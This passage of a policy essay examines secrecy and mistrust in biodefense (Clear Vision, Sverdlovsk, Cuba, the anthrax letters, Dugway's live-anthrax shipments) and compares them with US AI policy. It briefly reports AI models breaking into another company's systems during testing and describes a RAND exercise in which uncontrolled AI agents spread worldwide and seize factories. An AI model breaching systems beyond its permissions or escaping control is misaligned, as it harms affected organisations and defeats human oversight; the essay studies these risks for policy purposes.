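The Army had already learned that an open request could fail. In 1984 the government asked to build a large aerosol chamber for the most dangerous germs at Dugway Proving Ground, and the Senate refused, mainly because of fears that germs would escape. When the Army revived the plan in 1988, three congressional subcommittees held a joint hearing. The Army later converted old chambers elsewhere, which gave it new test facilities that few outsiders could argue about. There is no evidence that it did this to avoid another dispute.

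The American declarations covered only some of the Pentagon's biodefense work and none of the CIA's or the Energy Department's. Leitenberg thinks officials were relying on the wording of the form, which applies to facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefense. A nuclear weapons laboratory with a small biodefense program could fall outside that description.

Some officials seem to have gone much further, believing that the BWC did not bind every US department. An account of a November 2000 meeting of British and American military officials claimed that treaties including the BWC did not apply to the US Justice and Energy Departments. It suggested arranging for those departments to pursue promising technologies that the Pentagon could not. The subject was nonlethal weapons, but the same reasoning would apply to germs. Leitenberg called the idea ludicrous,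 and he was right, because the treaty binds the United States as a country. Tucker thought the Bush administration implied a similar exemption when it defended the missing declarations.

### Agencies that checked themselves

In 1975, Scowcroft described to President Ford an arrangement in which department heads certified their own compliance with the treaty. Little had changed by 2004, when each agency still policed its own biodefense work. The Pentagon had a Compliance Review Group to examine whether projects were legal, but Tucker points out that it did not answer to the National Security Council or the State Department. He worried that lawyers would come under pressure to find loopholes when their own agency stood to gain from a project.

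A new national board did not fill this gap. In March 2004 the Bush administration announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, after an expert panel recommended outside review of biological research that others could misuse. The board could only advise, and its mandate excluded government research that was "classified at its inception", so it could discuss a university's published experiment on a mouse virus but not a secret government experiment on a deadlier germ.

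An earlier attempt at outside review shows how classification can leave a simple question unanswered. In 1987 the Army Science Board was asked to examine, among other things, whether the Army was doing offensive biological work. According to Leitenberg, the board's report analyzed public attitudes instead, and added only that members who had received classified briefings could perhaps say more.

Review by other departments is not a reliable solution either, since the reviewers approved Clear Vision. Tucker accepted that senior officials could collude, and cited the Justice Department memorandum arguing that the president could disregard laws and treaties against torture.

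He still wanted a board from several departments to examine every threat assessment program, including those the government does not acknowledge. Agencies would also have to send detailed reports on classified work to the congressional intelligence committees. He also proposed confidential channels and legal protection for scientists who reported violations. The last proposal is probably the best safeguard against collusion, because it does not depend on the good faith of the people in charge.

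### The reaction abroad

Foreign governments had reason to feel misled, because the United States had long presented its declarations as the standard for others to follow. One European official feared that others could now pass off questionable work as biodefense, and said the projects made the gray areas between offense and defense "grayer still". But as of October 2001 the European Union had not officially discussed the reports, and the official expected Western governments to raise the matter privately.

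The lack of open protest is weak evidence that the secrecy did little damage. The story broke one week before the September 11 attacks, and few allies would have wanted to quarrel publicly with the United States in the weeks that followed. Some may also have believed the American assurances.

Secrecy more clearly harmed the negotiations over an inspection protocol. The Bush administration rejected the proposed protocol in August 2001, after six years of talks, partly because it feared that visits to American biodefense sites could expose classified threat assessments, as Tucker explains. It had other objections too, so the protocol might have failed anyway. But China had pressed the United States during the talks to declare all its biodefense activities and facilities, and the newspaper story made that demand look reasonable.

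The exposure does not seem to have reversed the trend. *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2012), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, described biodefense as increasingly secret in the United States and elsewhere, though it gave no figures.

### What deserves to stay secret

The official reason for classifying threat assessments was to keep terrorists from learning where the United States was vulnerable. This is a serious argument, and Leitenberg, a critic of the secret projects, provides some of the best evidence for it. For years a government agency cheaply sold declassified reports from the old American weapons program to buyers at home and abroad. Many contained production details for some of the most dangerous germs known. Officials began withdrawing the reports in 2002 but could not recall copies already sold.

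Leitenberg thought nobody should have released them, and that they would directly help any country trying to build a biological weapon. A mistaken release is permanent, but a government that has kept something secret for too long can always publish it later.

When the military sought to keep some research at Dugway classified in 1970, it also cited the need to analyze foreign germs and weapons that American intelligence had obtained. Publishing the results could reveal what the spies had found and perhaps how.

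Both arguments justify hiding a project's technical details, but rarely its existence. Tucker proposed that the United States declare every biodefense project, including classified ones, while leaving out details that would help someone make a weapon. Openness would be the default, and an agency that wanted secrecy would have to explain why.

The Pentagon could have declared its plan for Jefferson without describing any methods, and the Russians had already published their experiment. A short entry on Clear Vision would not have helped anyone build a bomb, though it would have started the legal argument several years earlier. Bacchus is the exception, because it tested whether anybody would notice the project, and an announcement would have spoiled the test. That reason for secrecy no longer applied after the test ended in 2000.

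### The unpublished rules for testing AI

The clearest dispute over secrecy in American AI policy concerns the models of American companies, not those of rivals. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on August 4 but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "baffling."

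Some of the contents leaked the same day. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities that would bring a closed model under review.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text in August and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's complaint that the government was deciding, with no oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release their products. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

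On October 30 it refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the refusal covered 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". For that document, officials claimed the legal exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications.

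This is milder than what happened in biodefense. The government has admitted that the framework exists and disclosed its title, date and length, which is more than any other country learned about Clear Vision from the American declarations.

Some secrecy about the tests is sensible, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA is to run classified benchmarks. But parts of the framework are not technical. Protect Democracy also asked which organizations count as "trusted partners" and what legal authority the government is using. It is hard to see how knowing the legal authority would help an attacker. The government can reasonably protect its lawyers' advice, but it could still name the law it relies on.

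Conner (2026) added in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies that want to test American models themselves would have good reason to ask whether it does.

Conner is a critic of the administration and works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several senators had also asked for information about the framework, so at least some members of Congress felt uninformed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, made a similar complaint to Semafor about licensing "behind closed doors".

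The secrecy could also make the reviews less effective. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the process. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worried that the government was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

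The NSA's role in the reviews creates a conflict of interest similar to the one Tucker saw in biodefense. The agency helps measure how dangerous new models are, and it has also been testing whether one of them can break into foreign networks. It might therefore want to keep using a model that an independent reviewer would restrict. No public evidence shows that this has affected a review, but outsiders would struggle to tell because the benchmarks are classified.

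### What outsiders can see of counter-AI work

The government has also published less about the weaknesses of Chinese models. In June, the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal.

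Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center resume publishing research on frontier AI models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) stressed the center's work on the risks of Chinese models. In his letter, Budd (2026) cited a published evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and argued that more such research would help American developers.

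Publishing an evaluation of that kind warns users about a model's faults, but it also shows DeepSeek what to fix. If the center shared its findings only inside the government, neither DeepSeek nor most American users would learn of them. The findings would then be more useful for attacking Chinese systems than for protecting people from them. The pause does not show that anyone intended this, but it made some of the government's most clearly protective work harder to see.

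Congress would learn more about counter-AI work under Harrigan's amendment than it did about the germ projects. The work would be classified, but the armed services committees would get a first report within 180 days, and later reports would include a classified list of priorities for countermeasures.

The plan's weakness is that the Pentagon's AI office would largely judge itself. It would run the countermeasures program, write the benchmarks for its own performance and explain any it missed. The amendment does not require anyone outside the Pentagon to check whether a countermeasure is legal or could spread to civilian systems. Members of Congress could ask, but they might not be able to tell from a list of priorities which projects to ask about.

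The office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, has cut the list of leaders on its website to two names. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who runs the Maven Smart System. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said this "isn't a minor detail". He and other experts wanted the office to be as open as its predecessor about who is accountable.

A source told Vincent that several senior posts were unfilled, so there may have been fewer people to list. A change to a website during a reorganization is also weak evidence of a hidden program. But the change is a bad sign for an office that may soon have a classified program to defeat Chinese AI.

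The Pentagon has been much more open about attacking its own equipment, as DARPA's public notices about SABER show. DARPA has good reason to keep the detailed results secret, because an enemy could use a list of ways to defeat American vehicles. Tucker's rule would allow that secrecy.

AI companies have also disclosed embarrassing failures. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic then acknowledged three similar cases, as Forlini noted. Nolan reported that Meta disclosed a breach during safety testing in early August. These admissions help outsiders understand what the models can do, but not what governments are doing with them.

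The NSA's testing of Mythos against foreign networks is the closest match to the secret germ projects. The public learned of the testing from unnamed officials, which is unsurprising because spy agencies do not normally announce which networks they hope to enter. It would be much more serious if the agency had also kept the work from the congressional intelligence committees.

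## How have states misread each other's programs?

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States prepared to answer a German biological weapons program that barely existed. Their fear was reasonable because German agents had infected Allied horses and mules during the First World War, and Germany had some of the best microbiologists in the world. By 1944 Allied planners worried that the new German flying bombs might carry botulinum toxin. The Allies made more than a million doses of vaccine against it for the troops who would land in Normandy.

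They also built weapons. British scientists tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, a Scottish island that remained unsafe for more than forty years. Britain made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax so its air force could retaliate against German livestock. The United States opened a research center at Camp Detrick in Maryland in 1943. The next year Britain ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the Americans, but the war ended before any arrived.

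Investigators who followed the Allied armies into Germany found scattered research, much of it on defense, and no stock of germ weapons. Hitler had forbidden offensive work. Part of the German effort was a reaction to signs of a French program, which German troops had found when they occupied Paris in 1940.

Allied scientists knew what they could do with anthrax and assumed that German scientists could do the same. The Germans did have the ability, but the Allies misjudged German policy, which they had no good way to observe. Meanwhile, they paid too little attention to Japan, which was killing prisoners in germ experiments and spreading plague in China. The Chinese government reported some of these attacks at the time, but American and British experts doubted the reports. The Allies seem to have expected the most from Germany, whose laboratories looked most like their own.

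### The program the West missed

The opposite mistake, about the Soviet Union, lasted much longer. The Soviet military had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. The government signed the BWC in 1972 and then greatly enlarged the program, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Some estimates put the program's peak staff at about 60,000. Lovelace, in his foreword to Leitenberg's 2005 study, called it the largest such program ever and dated its discovery to between 1989 and 1992.

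The clearest warning had come ten years earlier, in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which is a common source of the disease. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and the United States raised the matter publicly in March 1980.

Scientists could not settle the question from abroad. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up germ weapons, thought the Soviet explanation of bad meat plausible. Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences in 1988. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city to map where the victims had lived and worked. Most of these places lay in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and farm animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line, a pattern that bad meat would not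 explain. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

American officials were right about Sverdlovsk but probably wrong when they accused the Soviet Union in 1981 of supplying a toxin weapon, which refugees from Laos and Cambodia called yellow rain. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots offered as evidence were mostly pollen in bee droppings. The U.S. government never withdrew the accusation. In the mid-1980s, an ally following both disputes would have had little basis for believing one charge and rejecting the other.

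Even the officials who suspected a Soviet violation learned much about the program's size only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In the 1980s, the United States had published judgments about Soviet germ weapons, apparently based on satellite photographs, which cannot show what is being grown inside a building. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* finds no public account of the criteria the analysts used.

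Site visits helped, but visitors still had to rely heavily on judgment. The American and British experts who visited three Soviet reserve plants in 1993 also went to a fourth site, a research institute. It had no large production equipment, storage bunkers or machinery for filling weapons. The visitors saw only two floors of one of its several dozen buildings. One very experienced American nevertheless decided, from the order in which the laboratories were laid out, that they belonged to an offensive program. He may well have been right, but no treaty could rely on a test that only such a specialist can apply.

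Russia then gave outsiders reasons to stay suspicious. Leitenberg found that security officers still worked at the former weapons institutes and that a government order forbade discussion of the old program. Researchers therefore put cover stories in their résumés. Many senior administrators of the weapons program kept influential posts. None of this shows that weapons work continued, since a government might hide its past out of embarrassment. But a foreign analyst would struggle to tell whether Russia was hiding a past program or a current one.

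### What Moscow believed about Washington

Soviet scientists made the opposite mistake about the United States. Alibek, the former Biopreparat official, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's 1969 renunciation and assumed the Americans had hidden their program better. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured American sites, including Fort Detrick and the former production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. The tour convinced him that the American weapons program had ended.

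Alibek's account has the usual weakness of a defector's memoir, but the belief he describes makes sense. Biopreparat's managers were hiding weapons work behind civilian medicine, so they could easily imagine American officials doing the same. They also had some real evidence to misread after the CIA's forbidden stock of germs and toxins became public in 1975. A Soviet official who already suspected a secret program could mistake that small collection for part of a much larger one.

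People whose careers and budgets depended on an American threat had little reason to question the belief that the United States kept a secret program after 1969, so it is hard to separate what they thought from what they needed to say. Fear of such a program also cannot explain why the Soviet program began, about four decades before Nixon's announcement. At most it helps explain why Soviet leaders expanded their program after the United States had stopped.

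American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet Union's mistaken belief that the United States was secretly continuing the germ weapons work it had publicly given up. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and a historian of the Cold War, wrote in 2000 that American counterintelligence had fed Soviet military intelligence false information suggesting this. In a related operation, the FBI used a double agent to pass false documents about an American nerve gas. Such operations could lead an enemy to waste money on fruitless research, but they could also persuade it that it was falling behind.

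The timing fits, because the Soviet expansion came in the early 1970s, but the evidence that the deception mattered is otherwise weak. To show that it did, a historian would need Soviet records of who received the false reports, whether they believed them, and what they decided as a result. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published the fullest history of the program in 2012, had no access to the Soviet military's archives and relied heavily on interviews and on papers that a Communist Party official had kept. The deception may have strengthened a belief that Soviet officials already held, but the public record does not support the claim that it caused the expansion.

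The operation was reckless whatever its effect, because the United States was asking the Soviet Union to trust a treaty with no inspections while American agents were giving the Soviets a reason to distrust it.

### The charges against Cuba

After underestimating the Soviet program, American officials spent years suspecting other countries of having programs. In 2002, two State Department officials made such claims about Cuba without giving any evidence. Carl Ford, the department's head of intelligence, told the Senate on March 19 that Cuba had at least a limited offensive effort in biological warfare research. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, used almost the same sentence on May 6 and added that Cuba had supplied dual-use biotechnology to "other rogue states".

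The wording was careful. Bolton had asked the intelligence agencies to approve a sentence that officials could use with Congress. Asked how an "effort" differed from a "program", Ford replied that a program would be much more substantial than what the agencies had seen. The New York Times nevertheless reported that the administration had accused Cuba of producing small quantities of germs for use in war. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, later made the weaker claim that Cuba had the capacity to do such research.

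Leitenberg pointed out that almost every country in Europe has that capacity. Newspapers reported that Cuba was experimenting with anthrax and a few other germs, but this was no more informative, because American biodefense laboratories had worked with anthrax and dozens of other dangerous germs for thirty years. Within days of Bolton's speech, an unnamed official said that some Cuban projects could be dual use but probably weren't.

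Bolton repeated the charge on March 30, 2004, and still called Cuba a biological weapons threat. This time, though, he conceded that the intelligence was "problematic" and that some of it came from sources whose access, reliability and motivation were in doubt.

Cuba had offered a way to check when Fidel Castro said on television on May 10, 2002, that the country's institutes were open. Cuba had named 11 relevant institutes in its papers for the Biological Weapons Convention, and Leitenberg thought the United Nations or a regional body should have offered to send experts to all of them within a day. Instead, former President Jimmy Carter toured one institute that month, apparently without any technical specialists.

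In October a group arranged by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research organization, spent three days visiting nine sites. Only five of them were among the 11, and the group saw only two of the four institutes that Cuba had declared as having high-security laboratories. The group asked to see a military hospital in Havana because a leaked Pentagon report had named a new annex there as a suspected weapons site. The group listed the facility it saw at the hospital as an animal-feed factory. Iraq had used the same description as a cover story for Al-Hakam, so the label is weak evidence either way.

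The visitors had said from the start that they were not inspecting anything, so their tour could not clear Cuba. A real inspection would have raised a political problem. Leitenberg expected that if American officials asked to see a Cuban military site, Cuba would demand to see an American one, and the United States would refuse.

Leitenberg reports in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* that the United States later removed Cuba, Libya and Iraq from its list of countries with offensive programs. The American government had publicly made a serious charge against Cuba, based on intelligence that Bolton himself came to call problematic, and then quietly dropped it. The removal doesn't prove that Cuban scientists never did any weapons work.

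Cuba was part of a wider pattern of overcounting. American officials said that four countries had offensive programs in 1972 and ten by 1989, and the official count reached 13 in 2001. Leitenberg thinks the real number from the early 1970s to 1989 was probably four or five. If so, American agencies exaggerated the number of small programs while failing to see how large the biggest one was.

By January 2007 the agencies were more cautious. Michael Maples, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that China had enough biotechnology to develop and produce biological agents. He described India and Pakistan similarly. Iran and Syria were the only countries he said had active weapons programs. What he said about China, India and Pakistan would also have been true of the United States.

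Governments have also made charges they probably knew were false. Such charges are better evidence of what a government found useful to say than of what it believed. In 1968, East Germany accused West Germany of having an offensive program, when it almost certainly had none. Cuba has accused the United States of many germ attacks on its people, crops and animals, and experts outside Cuba regard these charges as fraudulent.

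### How Chinese officials read American biodefense

Chinese officials appear to have sincerely believed that the United States was maintaining an offensive biological weapons program. Leitenberg infers this from a handful of remarks and articles, because China rarely stated an official view. At the talks on an inspection protocol, one Chinese official said informally that there was basically no difference between offensive and defensive work. In April 2001 Long Zhou, a senior arms-control official at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in Beijing that defensive research "can easily be offensive".

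Some Americans shared Long Zhou's view. In 1984 the head of the American Society for Microbiology said that the Army had to do the same work for defense as for offense. Five months after Long Zhou spoke, the New York Times revealed the three secret American projects. He was right to suspect that the United States was doing more than it had declared, though this didn't make the work an offensive program.

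Other Chinese writing was careless. A general and his co-authors argued that the United States had kept a "latent capability" for germ warfare by doing defensive research at the Army's main biodefense laboratory. By that standard, Britain and Sweden also had a latent capability. An author at a military chemical defense institute in Beijing claimed that in a 1998 interview Hans Mark, the Pentagon's research director, had called for research on offensive biological and chemical weapons. The interview, published in *Jane's Defence Weekly*, did not mention American work on either.

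Leitenberg found this puzzling because China had many qualified scientists and a large embassy in Washington, whose staff could read the American press and talk to experts. He suspected that military and technical advisers were telling the foreign ministry that an American weapons program existed. Openness is therefore only a partial remedy for mistrust, because someone has to want to check the facts. Anyone in Beijing could have checked the Mark interview in a few minutes.

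### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Many Americans believe that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

The evidence that China is running the same race is thin. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that Chinese leaders do not talk or act, at least in public, as if they mean to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that people and companies linked to the United States have created almost all of the story of a race. Some of them probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which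 have privileged information and a commercial interest in the policies that a race would justify.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers mainly wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and that AGI was not their goal. He pointed to two national programs, a 2017 development plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI, but Chan thought the industry as a whole cared more about making models cheap, getting people to use them and putting them into robots and other machines.

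In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Worried Americans can fairly cite this as evidence that China wants to lead in AI. But a government can want the leading AI industry without sharing the belief behind American talk of a race, that one decisive system will determine who dominates the world.

Public documents can also mislead. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union falsely denied having a biological weapons program. Chinese policy is therefore worth checking against something harder for China to disguise, such as the number of advanced chips it has. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, and the data centers that supply it are visible from space.

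*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. They counted and measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then estimated the electrical power available to the computers from how much heat that equipment could remove. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held.

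The Chinese site has an estimated capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The likely range is 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times the central estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to about 141,000 by early 2028 and mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

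This compares only individual sites. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a country could also spread its chips over many smaller sites. National figures still show a wide gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei will probably produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

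Smuggling makes the Chinese total less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about eight times what Horinger holds, but the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. If the central estimate is right, about a third of China's computing power was smuggled in. Even so, these estimates don't suggest that China has secretly caught up.

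The compute gap is much better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so a government desperate to win the race might have the same data centers as one that wasn't racing. The satellite images also cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, though Cottier and Bye can infer from vapor above a cooling tower that a building is in use.

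China's drive to make its own chips is even easier to read in two ways. Chan likens it to the Manhattan Project, and an American who expects a race will see it as part of one. But Chan also explains that Chinese leaders made self-sufficiency a priority because of American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on advanced chips in 2022 and 2023. To those leaders, the drive may look like protection against a supplier that has already cut them off.

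### Military AI, and the view from Beijing

China wants AI for its armed forces. The State Council's 2017 plan called for using it in military command, war gaming and equipment. Chan notes that the country's military and security agencies have long sought AI for defense and attack, though he gives the subject only one sentence. The PLA's writings on fooling an enemy's AI, and the exercise in which decoys drew its fire, are more specific evidence.

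A system that picks out targets in drone footage could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan without being superintelligent, and China could build it with far less computing power than a frontier model needs. American planners therefore have good reason to study Chinese military AI, even if the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. But they would be wrong to treat evidence of one as evidence of the other. Harrigan's amendment makes that mistake easier by putting countermeasures against existing Chinese systems into an "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

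Little is public about how Chinese officials interpret American counter-AI programs. The Fudan University commentary on the June memorandum shows that Chinese scholars follow American policy closely, but not what the government concludes from it. American ambitions are public, so a Chinese analyst would not have to infer them from physical evidence such as cooling towers. The president talks about winning, a congressional commission has proposed a crash program to acquire AGI, and the House has voted to look for weaknesses in Chinese AI.

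An analyst in Beijing who read only the boldest statements could still exaggerate, seeing a single, determined American plan. The commission only makes recommendations, and Harrigan's amendment isn't law. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which a government bent on winning a race would be unlikely to do. They fear that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel forced to start if the American story becomes widely believed.

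### Who attacked Los Angeles?

Beliefs about a rival matter most when something has gone wrong and nobody knows who caused it. In October 2025, RAND published the results of an exercise on this problem, which researchers ran four times, starting that spring, with players acting as the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to recommend a response without knowing who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

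In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was behind it, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks before the system spread. RAND reports that the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

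In the scenario, therefore, officials who acted on their expectation of a Chinese attack would have turned against the country whose help they needed most. But if China had launched the attack, an American offer to work together on network security could have given it time and useful information.

The exercise is modest evidence about how real officials would behave. Analysts from RAND and other organizations filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs. All the roles were American, so nobody played a Chinese leader wondering whether the United States had released the agents. All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, which is unsurprising because the researchers made attribution difficult and invited the players to consider it. The more useful finding is that the players' preferred responses differed sharply depending on who was behind it.

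The players asked for better ways to trace AI agents to an owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting power and water systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could take those steps in the first hours, before they knew whether China was an enemy or a fellow victim.

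## Have defensive programs caused the harms they were meant to prevent?

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax bacteria to two US senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. Investigators did not know at first whether the sender was a foreign government, a terrorist group or a lone American. In February 2010 the FBI and the Justice Department announced their conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, had acted alone. If they were right, both the anthrax and the attacker came from a program meant to protect Americans from germ attacks.

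Defensive work can go wrong when a trusted insider misuses it, when staff make mistakes, or when outsiders steal what a program has made. There are public examples of all three, though some come from programs that were not really defensive.

### The anthrax letters

The letters killed five people: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Seventeen others fell ill. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. One mail center in Washington stayed closed for two years and another in New Jersey for more than three.

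Genetic tests led investigators to a single flask of anthrax spores that Ivins had created and maintained. The investigators ruled out the other people who had access to it, and found that Ivins had kept suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. As a motive, they proposed that his life's work seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested this evidence. Investigators had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, who had also worked at the laboratory, but cleared him after concluding that he never had access to the rooms where Ivins's flask was kept.

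The FBI asked the National Academies to check its science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) agreed that the letters contained a well-known strain called Ames, which nobody had genetically engineered. It found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it. Similar mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The review concluded that science alone could not settle where the bacteria came from, and it took no view on Ivins's guilt.

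Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, described the evidence as "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The FBI reasonably replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work, which the committee had not been asked to review.

Late in its work, the committee heard about samples from an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Some samples showed traces of Ames DNA, but the results were inconsistent and nobody could grow live bacteria from them. The committee wanted a more thorough review of these findings, including the classified ones.

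Whoever sent the anthrax letters, the bacteria in them almost certainly descended from a laboratory's research stock. They were of the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The strain went to the Army's laboratory, which later shared it with other laboratories. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it.

Tucker wrote in 2004, when the case was still open, that the skill needed to prepare such refined material suggested someone with experience inside biodefense. He may have been right about the person, but his argument from skill has not held up well. The National Research Council committee could not determine how skilled the sender was, and thought the preparation might have taken from two or three days to several months.

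The letters do not support Tucker's main complaint, about making new germs to study them. The bacteria were an ordinary strain that any laboratory testing an anthrax vaccine might keep, so a ban on creating more dangerous pathogens would have made no difference. Letting fewer people and laboratories handle live anthrax might have helped, but the government's response had the opposite effect. New biodefense funding drew thousands of academic scientists into research on dangerous germs.

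### Live anthrax by mistake

On May 22, 2015, a private company told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that it had found live anthrax spores in an Army shipment that should have contained only dead ones. The shipment came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which prepared killed anthrax for laboratories developing ways to protect soldiers from germ attacks.

The error turned out to be twelve years old. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) counted 194 laboratories that had received samples from the faulty batches, in all 50 states, Washington, D.C., three territories and nine foreign countries. A Pentagon review in July 2015 had counted only 86, in the United States and seven other countries, partly because it left out laboratories that had received samples secondhand. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted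 575 shipments.

Dugway's staff used radiation to kill the spores, then tested part of each batch for survivors. Bob Work, the deputy defense secretary, called the affair "a massive institutional failure", and the Pentagon's July review blamed the testing more than the radiation. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that, of the four Pentagon laboratories that handled anthrax, Dugway tested the smallest share of each batch. When staff checked the 33 batches still in storage with a newer test, 17 contained live spores.

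The Army's investigators found no single cause. Scientists did not know enough about how much radiation kills the spores or whether damaged spores can recover. The investigators also described a "culture of complacency" at Dugway going back to at least 2008. Managers had played down earlier accidents, and some employees had manipulated or carelessly filled in the certificates stating that the spores were dead. The investigators suggested holding 12 people accountable, including two former commanders of the site, but could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments.

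Officials reported no illnesses, and the Army concluded that the shipments had posed no risk to public health. But the Defense Department's inspector general found that weak oversight of the department's high-risk laboratories had put the public "at risk of inadequate protection" from germs. Richard Ebright, a biologist who has long criticized biodefense research, told National Geographic (2016) that each shipment had given its recipient a seed stock of virulent anthrax. He wanted a criminal investigation.

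The Army was probably right about the immediate danger, since the samples contained few live spores and went to laboratories. Ebright's point is about security, because a laboratory that held only dead anthrax did not have to register with the CDC. The Army had therefore sent a live germ to places outside the system meant to keep it from the wrong people. The public was protected there partly because nobody knew the labels were wrong.

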